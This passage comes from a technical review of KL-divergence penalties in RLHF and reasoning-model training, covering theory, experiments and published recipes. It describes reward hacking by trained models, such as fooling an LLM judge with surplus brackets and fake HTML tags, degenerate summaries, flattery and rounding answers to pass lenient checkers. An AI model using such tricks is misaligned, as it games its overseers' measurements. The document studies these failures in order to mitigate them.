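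None of these limits makes an imperfect proxy unhackable. Changing every response's probability by less than 10% of its base value keeps χ² below 0.01 and the ratio below 1.1, so both neighbourhoods contain open sets and Skalse and colleagues' theorem applies. Even the policies that Theorem 5.1 guarantees are better than the base form an open set, if there are any. In the easier bluffing example, the optimum at β = 1 is one of them. Moving another percentage point of probability from admissions to bluffs raises the proxy and lowers the true reward, yet Theorem 5.1 still guarantees that the policy is better than the base. Like Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' two-policy guarantee, the theorem covers only comparisons with the base policy.

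### When no penalty weight works

Not training at all guarantees doing no worse than the base policy, so a penalty is useful only if some weight λ suppresses the hack and still permits the improvement. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested whether such a weight existed in four gridworlds. For each random seed, they trained three policies: one trained in a version of the world without the hack and then frozen, a hacking one trained on the proxy, and a good one trained on the true reward. They then checked whether any λ made the good policy score highest on proxy reward minus λ times divergence from the frozen policy.

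Suppose the frozen policy scores 0 on the proxy, the good one scores 10 at a divergence of 5, and the hacking one scores 40 at a divergence of 10. The good policy beats the frozen one only if λ is below 2 and beats the hacking one only if λ is above 6, so no weight does both. In general, for a suitable weight to exist, the proxy reward gained per unit of added divergence must be lower between the good policy and the hacking one than between the frozen policy and the good one.

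A workable weight existed in 42 of the 160 cases, which covered ten seeds, two divergences (KL and √χ²) and two ways of turning the learned values into a policy. A single gridworld accounted for 29 of the 42, and none came from another gridworld in which a switch makes worthless rocks look valuable.

This result does not contradict Theorem 5.1, which does not guarantee an improvement. The test also only ranks finished policies, and training with the penalty might have found an intermediate one. But the result does show how much the penalty's success depends on the base policy. Both papers used a tomato-watering world. Laidlaw and colleagues built their base policy by training on the true reward and adding 10% random actions, so it was already close to a good policy, and the penalty worked very well. Opryshko and colleagues started from a policy trained in a different version of the world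 and found a workable penalty weight in only 3 of 40 cases.

Their own method drops the penalty. It forecasts how training would go with and without each surprising new experience, and discards the experience if including it would lower the agent's current estimate of its return. It performed nearly as well as the policies trained on the true reward, but it needs some initial data free of hacking.

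### The unknown correlation

Setting λ requires knowing r, and a small r leaves little to gain. The proxy's rise, measured in standard deviations, can never exceed √χ², so as r approaches zero the prescribed penalty cancels any possible gain and the best policy is the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the guaranteed improvement is at most about (r/2)√χ² when r is small. The tighter bound doubles this to about r√χ². Liu and colleagues train against the worst case directly and report better worst-case returns than the original method in five environments, but they also have to choose r.

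There is some reason to assume that r is high for a learned reward model. If the model's mean squared error on the base policy's behaviour is at most 10% of the true reward's variance, r is at least 0.9. For a language model, however, part of the correlation may come from differences between prompts. If the easier and harder bluffing questions are equally common, the overall correlation is 0.23, partly because both rewards are higher on easy questions, but training cannot make the questions easier. Subtracting each reward's average on each question lowers r to 0.14 without changing any comparison between policies.

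Rare responses are harder to deal with. Suppose both rewards have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.95 on the base policy's usual responses, but one response in a million has a true reward of −1,000 and a proxy reward of +5. These rare responses double the variance of the true reward and reduce r to 0.67. An expert who scored 10,000 responses would have a 99% chance of seeing none of them, and the developer would then set λ at less than half of what the theorem requires.

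## How much KL preference-based training spends, and what the penalty buys

Developers who fine-tune a model on human preferences seldom know how well their proxy correlates with the true reward. They can measure the model's KL divergence from the reference model in nats, and sometimes how much the reward increased as a result.

In their early experiment, Ziegler and colleagues aimed for a KL divergence of 8 nats over 24 tokens. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained chat models of up to 52 billion parameters and found that reward grew roughly with the square root of KL, so doubling the gain in reward takes about four times the divergence. Normally distributed rewards would produce the same law at the penalized optimum. Bai and colleagues measured reward by the reward model's own score, so the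 law describes the proxy. They also found that their reward models became less accurate when both responses in a comparison scored highly, and training moves the policy toward such high-scoring responses.

A developer can also use a reward model without any training, by sampling n responses and keeping the one with the highest score. The KL divergence of this best-of-n policy has a standard formula:

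KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

To derive it, let u be the fraction of the base policy's responses that score below a given response. For a single sample, every value of u between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For the best of n samples, the density at u is n × u^(n−1), because the other n − 1 samples must all score lower. The KL divergence is the average of ln(n × u^(n−1)) under that density. The average of ln u is −1/n, which gives the formula. (If responses tie or repeat, the true divergence is lower.)

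The formula gives 1.84 nats for n = 16, the setting Bai and colleagues used most often when they collected comparisons this way, and 5.91 nats for n = 1,000. If scores are normally distributed, no policy can gain more than 1.92 standard deviations of proxy reward at a KL of 1.84 nats, and best-of-16 gains 1.77. At 5.91 nats, the limit is 3.44 and best-of-1,000 gains 3.24. Best-of-n therefore comes close to the largest gain possible at its KL, which makes it a useful standard for judging reinforcement learning.

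### A reward model in place of the humans

Collecting enough human ratings to follow the true reward through a whole training run is expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of the humans. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. They used its scores to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels, then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy. They used both best-of-n and PPO, mostly with no KL penalty, and tracked the gold score throughout.

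The gold score first rose and then fell. Writing d for √KL, Gao and colleagues fitted one curve to each method:

- Best-of-n: gold reward = d(a − b d)
- Reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(a − b ln d)

Here a and b are fitted constants that differ between the two methods. The paper calls them α and β, but this β is not the KL coefficient. The researchers proposed the best-of-n curve after seeing data up to n = 1,000, then found that it held at n = 60,000, a KL divergence of 10 nats. The second curve is infinitely steep at zero, so they expect it to fail for very small divergences.

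The constants a and b determine the KL at which gold reward peaks. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = a/(2b), and gold reward returns to its starting value at twice that d, which is four times the peak KL. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), and gold reward returns to its starting value at 7.4 times the peak KL. A developer who overshoots the peak by 20% or 30% therefore loses little gold reward.

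The peak is hard to locate because it depends heavily on the reward model, so no single KL budget could suit all the proxies. In the reinforcement learning runs, a was nearly the same for every size of proxy, while b shrank as the proxy grew. The peak's location depends exponentially on a/b, so raising a/b from 3 to 3.5 would move the peak from 55 nats to 148. More preference data also raised the gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

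Policy size mattered much less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL as the smaller policy's.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, both to raise the gold score and to drive it back down. Without a penalty, its KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL is a poor way to compare different optimization methods. A policy can increase its KL through changes that affect neither the proxy nor the gold reward, while a small, targeted change can alter its behaviour a great deal. When they compared the two methods at equal proxy reward, the results looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak in gold reward.

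The reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, using GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score. The curve predicted win rates with half the error of a quadratic function of KL.

### The penalty as early stopping

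In one set of experiments, Gao and colleagues varied the KL coefficient while keeping the policy and the proxy reward model at 1.2 billion parameters each. At any given KL, the penalized runs had a higher proxy reward than the unpenalized ones, but no higher gold reward.

So the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved. A penalized run that settled at 30 nats would have the same gold reward as an unpenalized run stopped at 30 nats. The penalty determined where on the curve training ended, and stopping training early could have done the same. The extra proxy reward brought no gain in gold reward and made the final policy look better than it was.

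These results fit poorly with the Bayesian account of the penalty. The exponential tilt has the highest proxy reward of any policy at its KL divergence, so a penalized run that gets more proxy reward per nat is closer to the tilt. In these experiments, getting closer to the tilt did not increase gold reward.

The result may depend on the training algorithm, though. PPO already discourages each update from moving far from the previous policy, which slows the growth of KL from the base policy. This indirect penalty seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, and Gao and colleagues did not know why. An explicit penalty might do more for an algorithm that lacks the indirect one.

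Experiments from 2026 suggest that the KL penalty improves the trained model. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models to follow instructions from the AlpacaFarm dataset, using a simplified form of GRPO that makes one update per batch. They stopped every run early based on its win rate during training, and tuned the penalty coefficient. GPT-4.1 Nano then compared the models' responses with reference responses. The 3-billion-parameter model won 26.3% of comparisons before this training, 44.2% after training without a penalty and 52.8% after training with one. The 1.5-billion-parameter model won 20.6%, 21.7% and 27.6%, respectively.

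The penalty raised the win rate even in runs that already stopped early, which suggests that it is more than a form of early stopping. But the gain was smaller than the variation between repeats. When the researchers repeated the whole procedure for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, with new starting models and new reward models, the penalized win rate ranged from 25.1% to 38.5%.

### A hundred nats for a two-line summary

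In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Ono, Ackermann and colleagues trained Pythia 1B, a small open model, to summarize Reddit posts in at most 53 tokens. They used an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. At β = 0.01, the gold reward peaked at a KL of about 100 nats and then declined. That is at least 1.9 nats per token, nearly six times the rate that Ziegler and colleagues allowed.

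A limit of 100 nats gives no useful protection by itself, because it would allow a response with a base probability of one in 10^43 to become certain. The penalty for 100 nats at this setting is also small, only one point of proxy reward.

The model beat human-written summaries in 15.7% of comparisons before reinforcement learning, 55.8% at its best point during training, and 21.0% by the end. One of its late summaries was a string of fragments separated by slashes, and by then the reward model ranked the model's responses little better than chance. On AlpacaFarm, two Qwen2.5 models trained with a penalty finished below where they started, one falling from 37.8% to 26.9% and the other from 47.9% to 42.3%, so both had hacked their reward by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition.

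Like Moya and colleagues, Ono and colleagues object that a KL penalty controls how far a policy moves but not in which direction. Their method tries to control the direction. For each response, they calculate the smallest change to the reward model's final layer that would move the response's score across GRPO's group average and so reverse the update. If a small change is enough, the response gets less weight in the update, and the most doubtful responses get a negative weight. With this method and the same β of 0.01, the Pythia model finished at 60.0%, higher than the ordinary run at its best. Much of the gain came from giving less weight to responses close to the group average, which gave 54.3% on its own.

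The new weights did not replace the penalty. At β = 0.001, the gold reward collapsed with or without them.

The 21.0% figure probably understates what an ordinary penalty can do. Ono and colleagues tried coefficients of 0, 0.001, 0.005, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2 for this model and chose the one with the best final win rate. Ackermann and colleagues used the same base model, task and gold model, but searched between 0.03 and 0.08, where Ono and colleagues tried no values. Their ordinary penalized run reached 62.2%. They also trained the reward model on more than twice as many comparisons (278,000 against 116,000), so the coefficient may not explain the whole difference.

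Better data helped. When Ono and colleagues generated five times as many comparisons and retuned β, ordinary penalized training reached 63.3%, slightly more than their new method had achieved with the smaller dataset. Retraining the reward model on the policy's own responses during the run also helped, raising the result from 21.0% to 57.6% in a single trial. Both changes make the proxy more accurate where the policy moves, but they don't limit how far it may move.

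### Moving the reference

With a fixed reference, the penalty holds the policy back more as the policy improves and moves further from the base policy. A reference reset replaces the base policy in the penalty with the current model. The divergence in the penalty drops to zero, and training continues with the same β.

Each stretch of training between reference resets may move the policy only a short distance, but nothing limits the total distance it moves. Suppose the base policy produces a hack once in a million responses, the proxy gives 1 to the hack and 0 to everything else, and β is 0.3. Suppose also that each stretch runs until the policy reaches its penalized optimum, and that the reference then resets to that policy.

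| Leg | Rate of the hack afterwards | KL from the latest reference (nats) | KL from the original base policy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003% | 0.00007 | 0.00007 |
| 2 | 0.08% | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 2.2% | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 38% | 0.81 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 95% | 0.72 | 12.8 |

Without resets, training at β = 0.3 would have ended at the first row. Resetting the reference lets the hack take over, even though the policy moves less than one nat from its reference in each leg. A developer who logs only the divergence from the latest reference would see nothing unusual, because the divergences over the five legs add up to 1.6 nats, while the policy is 12.8 nats from where it started.

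Each leg multiplies a response's weight by exp(r/β), where r is its proxy reward. After k legs the weight has been multiplied by exp(kr/β), the same as in a single run with a coefficient of β/k. Ackermann and colleagues derive this equivalence. In the example, five legs at β = 0.3 produce the same policy as one run at β = 0.06. If proxy rewards are normally distributed, k legs of equal length produce k² times the KL divergence from the base policy that one leg does, so ten legs of one nat each reach 100 nats.

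Resets worked better in practice than slowly weakening the penalty, although in theory the two amount to the same thing. Ackermann and colleagues reset the reference every 200 steps on the summarization task and measured how often the gold model rated the trained model's summary above a human's.

| Model | Before | Fixed reference | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
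| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

They then checked whether a weaker penalty explained the gains. For Pythia 1B, no fixed coefficient matched the resets on a plot of gold reward against KL from the original model. They also tried a decaying penalty, which kept the original reference but divided β by 2 in the second leg, by 3 in the third and so on. This has the same optimum as resetting the reference after every leg. It beat the fixed penalty but fell short of the resets. After about 1,200 steps, a run with resets at β = 0.3 had a proxy reward close to that of a run without resets at β = 0.06, as the theory predicts. However, the run with resets had a clearly higher gold reward.

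Two training runs can have the same optimum and similar proxy rewards but still differ in true reward. In practice, training does not reach the exact optimum, and the path it takes evidently affects the true reward. Gao and colleagues' finding that gold reward depends only on KL does not hold here.

Ackermann and colleagues think the benefit comes from training each leg long enough to settle on a flat part of the proxy reward, where small changes to the model's weights hardly change the score. They argue that a reward model's mistakes often look like sharp peaks, such as a wrong answer that scores well only in one odd format. During each leg, the gradient of the reward spiked and then shrank, and the reward model's error on the policy's responses shrank with it. The advantage did not fully carry over to AlpacaFarm, where resets did slightly worse than a fixed reference for the 1.5-billion-parameter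 model (27.1% against 27.6%) and clearly worse for the 3-billion-parameter one (49.2% against 52.8%).

Resets keep the old reward model. Developers can instead collect new preferences as the policy changes and train a new reward model for each leg, as Bai and colleagues did roughly once a week for five weeks. Gao and colleagues used their fitted curve to estimate the benefit. If a run covers a distance d in k equal legs, and each leg starts afresh on the curve, the final gold reward is

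k × (d/k)(a − b ln(d/k)) = d(a − b ln d) + b d ln k.

The last term is the gain from refreshing the reward model. It grows with distance, so new preferences help most in runs that move far from the starting policy. The estimate assumes that a and b are the same in every leg and that √KL distances add up. It must fail once the legs become very short.

### Penalizing the gradient

If flat regions are what matter, a developer can train for them directly. Gradient regularization does this by subtracting a multiple of the squared length of the reward's gradient with respect to the model's weights from the training objective. To estimate the penalty's effect, the training code takes a tiny trial step along the gradient, computes the gradient again and compares the two. The penalty doesn't involve the base policy, so it sets no KL budget.

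On AlpacaFarm, gradient regularization without a KL penalty reached 29.2% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 59.2% for the larger one, better than a fixed reference or resets. It looks weaker on the summarization task. Ackermann and colleagues compared versions of the method in single runs with Pythia 1B, and the best result was 58.4%, which is below what they report elsewhere for the fixed penalty and 20 points below resets.

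The method's proofs also assume a setting that differs from language models, in which a policy picks from a continuous range of actions with normally distributed noise and the true reward changes smoothly from one action to the next. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model could have a flat region where its rewards are wrong, and the method would then steer training towards that region.

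They also tested gradient regularization on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with two kinds of automatic reward. One was a program that compared the final answer with the correct one. The other was a small language model that was given the correct answer and scored the response from 1 to 5. Both added points for formatting. The table shows accuracy after training.

| | Program, 0.5B | Program, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
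|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularization | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

When the program checked answers, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's score by eight points and made almost no difference to the larger, 1.5-billion-parameter model. When the judge checked them, the penalty prevented the larger model from collapsing. Without the penalty, models learned to fool the judge with surplus brackets and invented HTML tags, and the larger model ended up almost unable to solve problems it had often solved before training.

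The comparison has two caveats. In the smaller model's unregularized run with the judge, accuracy peaked early, so stopping at the peak would have avoided part of the loss. The KL runs also used a single untuned coefficient, β = 0.05, and a better choice might have sacrificed less accuracy with the program or preserved more with the judge.

Even the program was an imperfect proxy, because it gave up to 3 points for formatting and only 2 for a correct answer. The unregularized 0.5-billion-parameter model earned the formatting points more reliably than the gradient-regularized one but solved fewer problems.

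### Penalizing a tenth of the samples

If a KL penalty helps where the proxy reward is wrong and only hinders training where the proxy is right, it makes sense to apply the penalty selectively. *GARDO* tries this on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a text-to-image model. Its training code ranks the images in each batch by the proxy reward and by two other reward models. An image is suspicious if it ranks much higher on the proxy than on the others, and only the most suspicious images, about 10% of each batch, incur a KL penalty. The reference model resets when the KL divergence passes a threshold or after a maximum number of steps, whichever comes first.

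The researchers trained the model on two proxies, one for rendering text legibly and one for following instructions about objects, counts and positions. They then scored the images with HPSv3, a model of human preferences that they had not used in training.

| Method | Text proxy | HPSv3 | Object proxy | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.58 | 9.70 | 0.63 | 9.70 |
| No penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 0.94 | 6.91 |
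| Penalty on every image (β = 0.01) | 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.81 | 10.17 |
| Selective penalty and resets (β = 0.04) | 0.91 | 9.22 | 0.95 | 8.61 |
| The same with a bonus for varied images | 0.92 | 9.75 | 0.95 | 9.27 |

The selective penalty let the proxy reward rise almost as fast as with no penalty and avoided much, but not all, of the damage to image quality. Only the ordinary penalty kept HPSv3 above the original model's score on both tasks, but it yielded less proxy reward. The bonus for variety accounts for a good part of the full method's result. When the researchers continued the text run from 600 steps to 1,400, the proxy rose to 0.96 and HPSv3 fell from 9.75 to 9.51.

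A separate counting task shows that the ordinary penalty can limit improvement. The researchers trained the model on images of one to nine objects and then asked for ten, which the original model managed 1% of the time. Training without a penalty raised this to 28%, training with a penalty on every image at β = 0.04 raised it to 9%, and GARDO raised it to 38%.

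## Why reasoning training weakened or dropped the penalty

Many developers who train models on automatically checked answers no longer use a KL penalty. Reasoning models learn largely through this kind of training (RLVR) on mathematics, code and similar problems, and often write thousands of tokens before answering. The first widely copied recipe for this training included a KL penalty, but by mid-2025 many published recipes had cut the penalty to almost nothing or removed it.

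### From GRPO to β = 0

Most of these recipes descend from GRPO, which the Chinese lab DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) with a KL penalty in its objective. Lambert explains that RLHF code traditionally subtracts the penalty from the reward. GRPO adds it to the training loss instead, which keeps it simple to compare rewards within each group.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) kept the penalty but set β to only 0.001. DeepSeek trained one model, R1-Zero, for 10,400 steps by reinforcement learning alone and replaced the reference with the current model every 400 steps. The report explains that the policy can diverge significantly from the initial reference over thousands of steps, and that updating the reference balances exploration against stability. If training had reached the penalized optimum in each of the 26 stretches, the final policy would match the optimum of a single run with β at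 about 0.00004.

Three reports set β to zero in March 2025: *DAPO*, from ByteDance and Tsinghua University; *Open-Reasoner-Zero*; and *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, by Liu, Chen and colleagues, which introduced a simplified GRPO called Dr. GRPO. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* and Mistral's *Magistral* did the same within three months.

Other developers kept the penalty. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) names Light-R1 and Logic-RL as projects that kept it and still reported substantial improvements. ProRL, a method for much longer training runs, combined the penalty with reference resets. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) varied the penalty's strength by subject.

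Recipes from 2026 that leave out the penalty include *DeepTool*, for models that use tools; *Aryabhata 2* (Rastogi, Singh and colleagues), for Indian entrance examinations; and *Learning When to Think* (Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet), for models that choose how long to reason. The table's entries for GLM-4.5, Olmo 3, Kimi and ProRL rely on the account in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann and colleagues).

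| Recipe | Date | β | Reference resets | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeekMath* | February 2024 | Above 0 | In iterative variants | Regularization |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | January 2025 | 0.001 | Every 400 steps | Balances exploration and stability |
| *DAPO* | March 2025 | 0 | – | Long reasoning diverges from the initial model |
| Dr. GRPO | March 2025 | 0 | – | Rule-based checkers; saves memory and computation |
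| *Open-Reasoner-Zero* | March 2025 | 0 | – | Better results; faster training |
| Skywork-OR1 | May 2025 | 0 | – | The penalty pulled the policy back to the reference |
| ProRL | 2025 | Above 0 | When reward stagnates | Resets stop the penalty from dominating |
| *Magistral* | June 2025 | 0 | – | The policy diverges anyway; computing cost |
| GLM-4.5, Olmo 3 | 2025 | 0 | – | Allows more deviation from the base model |
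| Kimi | 2025 | Above 0 | Not given | Training stability |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | December 2025 | Varies; weak or 0 for mathematics | Not given | Subjects benefit from different strengths |
| *DeepTool* | May 2026 | 0 | – | None given |
| Aryabhata 2 | May 2026 | 0 | – | Not enough GPU memory for two models |
| *Learning When to Think* | August 2026 | 0 | – | The penalty limits exploration |

A recipe may not use the KL penalty even when its published loss includes one. *DeepTool*, for example, gives a loss with a KL term but lists the term's coefficient as 0.0.

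The table covers only developers who publish their settings, so the shift among open recipes may not reflect what closed laboratories do. According to *DAPO*, OpenAI's post on o1, its first reasoning model, concealed key training details. Outsiders cannot tell from the post whether o1 was trained with a penalty.

### A checker in place of a reward model

Liu and colleagues give the clearest argument for setting β to zero. The penalty is usually used because a reward model may inaccurately score responses unlike those it was trained on. They conclude that this is no longer a concern with a rule-based checker, because it isn't trained on examples.

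An early experiment supports part of this argument. *(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024) trained a language model on number puzzles with no KL penalty (β = 0). Performance improved throughout training when the reward was exact. When the reward came from a reward model, performance improved for 2,500 steps and then fell below its starting level, as the language model began to write responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. Adding a KL penalty did not solve the problem, because a strong penalty prevented learning and a weak one still let performance drop.

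DeepSeek made a similar distinction. For reasoning in *DeepSeek-R1*, it used only rule-based rewards because it had found that large-scale training led to hacking of neural reward models. It did need reward models for general conversation, but used them only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps because longer training risked reward hacking. That stage kept most of the earlier settings, so DeepSeek seems to have relied more on limiting training with the reward models than on the KL penalty.

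But the argument of Liu and colleagues is too strong. A checker's rules stay the same during training, but the responses it grades change. The checker for Aryabhata 2 accepts a numerical answer that is within 1% of the correct answer or differs from it by at most 0.01, so it accepts 0 when the correct answer is 0.004. This does little harm while the model rarely rounds small answers to zero, but training can make such rounding common. Like a reward model, a checker can therefore grade nearly all of the base policy's responses correctly and still misgrade many of the trained policy's.

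The argument also does not extend to a language model acting as judge, even one that has the correct answer. Ackermann and colleagues' larger model collapsed when trained against such a judge without a penalty. *DeepSeek-V3.2* trains on reasoning, agent tasks and general requests together, scoring the first two with rules and the third with a reward model. For such a mix, adjusting the penalty by subject makes more sense than dropping it everywhere.

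### Whether long reasoning has to move far

*DAPO* calls the restriction unnecessary because a model trained for long reasoning can diverge significantly from its starting point. *Magistral* adds that under GRPO the policy diverges substantially even with the penalty. These observations show that the penalty was too weak to keep the policy near its starting point, but not that keeping it there would have been useless. For a reward between 0 and 1 and β = 0.001, the bound of 1/β allows a divergence of 1,000 nats, so large divergence is unsurprising.

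Better accuracy does not by itself require much divergence. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. By the data-processing inequality, that change needs an average KL divergence of at least

0.779 × ln(0.779/0.156) + 0.221 × ln(0.221/0.844) ≈ 0.96 nats.

At β = 0.001, the penalty for a divergence of 0.96 nats is about a thousandth of a point of reward. That divergence is a minimum, and a policy could reach it only by making its existing correct solutions more common while changing nothing else. R1-Zero also learned to write much longer responses with more checking and revision, which adds to the divergence. Perhaps a network cannot become this accurate without such changes, but it does not follow from the accuracy figures alone that the divergence must reach hundreds of nats.

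### Memory and computing time

Calculating the penalty requires the reference model's probability for every token in a response. Rastogi and colleagues removed the penalty because the policy and a reference model did not both fit on their two H100 GPUs. Their base model has 21 billion parameters, so a second copy at 16 bits per parameter would take about 42 gigabytes.

However, Rastogi and colleagues trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. These matrices had only 32 million parameters, or 0.15% of the total. Switching them off restores the base model, so the same copy of the weights can supply the reference probabilities. This takes an extra pass through the model but hardly any extra memory. The obstacle may therefore have been their software rather than the penalty itself.

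When developers train all the weights, they need a second, frozen copy of the model as the reference, but it takes much less memory than the training state. A common set-up stores about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, gradients and optimizer, and the reference adds two more.

The extra computing time can also be small. In one of Ackermann and colleagues' mathematics experiments, generating each batch of responses took 7.4 seconds and updating the policy took 0.06 seconds. Running the responses once through a reference model should take less time than the update, so it would have added less than 1% to the total. *Magistral* calls the resources used by the reference copy unjustified, which is reasonable if the penalty achieves nothing. But saving those resources is a weak reason on its own to drop a useful safeguard.

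### What the penalty costs in accuracy

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* tested a 7-billion-parameter model with different combinations of a KL term in the loss and a KL penalty in the reward. The version with neither had the best average benchmark score, and its responses grew longest. In Skywork's comparison, also on a 7-billion-parameter model, a KL term in the second stage of training quickly pulled the policy's divergence from the reference model back towards zero. Accuracy on AIME 2024 then levelled off, according to the survey.

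These tests show that a penalty can block learning, but how much it does so depends heavily on β. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compared models trained at two penalty strengths with ordinary GRPO. The penalty preserved accuracy at β = 0.001 but lowered it by more than five percentage points at β = 0.1. Model size may matter too, since Ackermann and colleagues' penalty noticeably lowered accuracy only in the smaller of their two models when a program checked the answers.

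The tandem experiment also tested whether the penalty kept the trained model compatible with the original model, by having the original take over from it. At β = 0.1, the trained model's text was the most predictable to the original model, but the pair's accuracy was the lowest of all the methods. At β = 0.001, the pair did no better than with ordinary GRPO.

*DAPO*, though influential, does not show how much removing the KL penalty contributed to its results. It adds five changes to plain GRPO in turn, raising accuracy on AIME 2024 from 30% to 50%. Removing the penalty is not one of those five changes.

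Kassenaar and colleagues worry that a penalty would stop the model from exploring. Their model learns to begin each response with a token that selects no thinking, short thinking or long thinking, and the base model never produces such a token unprompted. If the base probability were one in a million, making the token certain would add 13.8 nats to the KL divergence, which would reduce the reward by 0.014 at β = 0.001 and by 0.55 at β = 0.04. A response without the token scores −0.5 and one with it scores at least 0, so the smaller penalty would hardly discourage the new behaviour.

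Sampling was a larger obstacle than the penalty, because training cannot reinforce a behaviour that the model never samples, even with the penalty removed. So for the first steps of training, the researchers had to force some responses to start with each token.

### Runs that fail without the penalty

Some training runs need at least a small penalty. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that training on questions about visual scenes easily collapsed at β = 0, and that a β of only 0.0001 prevented this. Although a penalty that small can stabilize training, its 1/β bound is 10,000 nats, which is far too loose to rule out any plausible hack.

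Instability is also common when the model learns from old samples. Large training systems often generate responses while updating the model, so the responses come from a version several updates out of date. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model this way on arithmetic puzzles. Runs without a penalty were unstable, but a penalty with β = 0.005 kept training stable, provided the code applied it in a suitable form.

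*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GRPO's error rose during training when the reward arrived only at the end of a task and β was zero. Adding a penalty with β = 0.04 fixed this. These models were trained from scratch and had no base policy, so the penalty measured divergence from the recent policy that had generated the samples. Such a penalty steadies each round of updates but doesn't limit how far the policy can move over the whole of training.

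Developers also still use the penalty where no checker exists. For questions with free-form answers, *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) rewards reasoning that makes a reference answer more probable. The researchers added a KL term to stabilize the model's written reasoning, and a larger coefficient was better at keeping it from becoming trivially short.

### Three estimates of KL

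Even in a run with β above zero, coding mistakes like those that Tang and Munos found can change the penalty. Their effect depends on how the code estimates KL from sampled tokens. Let r be the reference policy's probability for a sampled token divided by the current policy's. The three standard estimates are

- k1 = −ln r
- k2 = (ln r)²/2
- k3 = r − 1 − ln r.

The table uses the model whose flattery rate rises from 1% to 50%, and treats the choice between flattery and frankness as a single token. The true KL divergence is 1.61 nats. The last column gives the effect of differentiating each estimate directly in the loss, using samples from the current policy.

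| Estimate | Value for flattery | Value for frankness | Average | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 3.91 | −0.68 | 1.61 | Zero |
| k2 | 7.65 | 0.23 | 3.94 | That of the true KL |
| k3 | 2.93 | 0.30 | 1.61 | That of KL with the policies swapped |

*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives these results in general. k1 and k3 equal the KL on average but have the wrong gradient. k2 has the right gradient, though its value is wrong. GRPO uses k3, which is never negative and varies less between samples than k1. Because only the gradient affects training, a GRPO run can log an accurate KL while penalizing something else.

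Swapping the policies matters most for rare behaviour. In the earlier example of a one-in-a-million hack that alone earns reward, the true KL penalty at β = 0.3 keeps the optimal policy's rate of hacking at 0.003%. If p is the rate of hacking, the swapped divergence is close to −ln(1 − p), which does not depend on how rare the hack was at first. The objective is then approximately

p + β ln(1 − p),

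and it peaks at p = 1 − β, or 70%. Training would still have to sample the hack before it could reinforce it. But once that happens, k3 gives almost none of the extra protection against rare behaviour that the KL penalty gives in theory.

*On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) identifies another error in GRPO's penalty. GRPO updates the policy several times on each large batch of responses, so later updates use samples from an older policy. GRPO should correct for this by multiplying each k3 value by an importance weight (the token's current probability divided by its probability when sampled), but it omits the weight.

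As an exaggerated example, suppose the model flattered 20% of the time when it generated the batch and now flatters 50% of the time. The unweighted average of k3 is 0.2 × 2.93 + 0.8 × 0.30, or about 0.82 nats, which is half the true divergence of 1.61. Applying importance weights of 2.5 for flattery and 0.625 for frankness corrects the average to 1.61.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* adds the missing importance weight and differentiates through it, which also corrects the swapped gradient. The paper reports that the original k3 produced noisy updates and unstable training when a sampled token had become much less likely than under the reference policy. If the reference gives a token a probability of 50% and the current policy gives it 0.01%, the original gradient multiplies that token's contribution by 5,000. With the correction, the factor is the natural logarithm of 5,000, about 8.5, times the importance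 weight.

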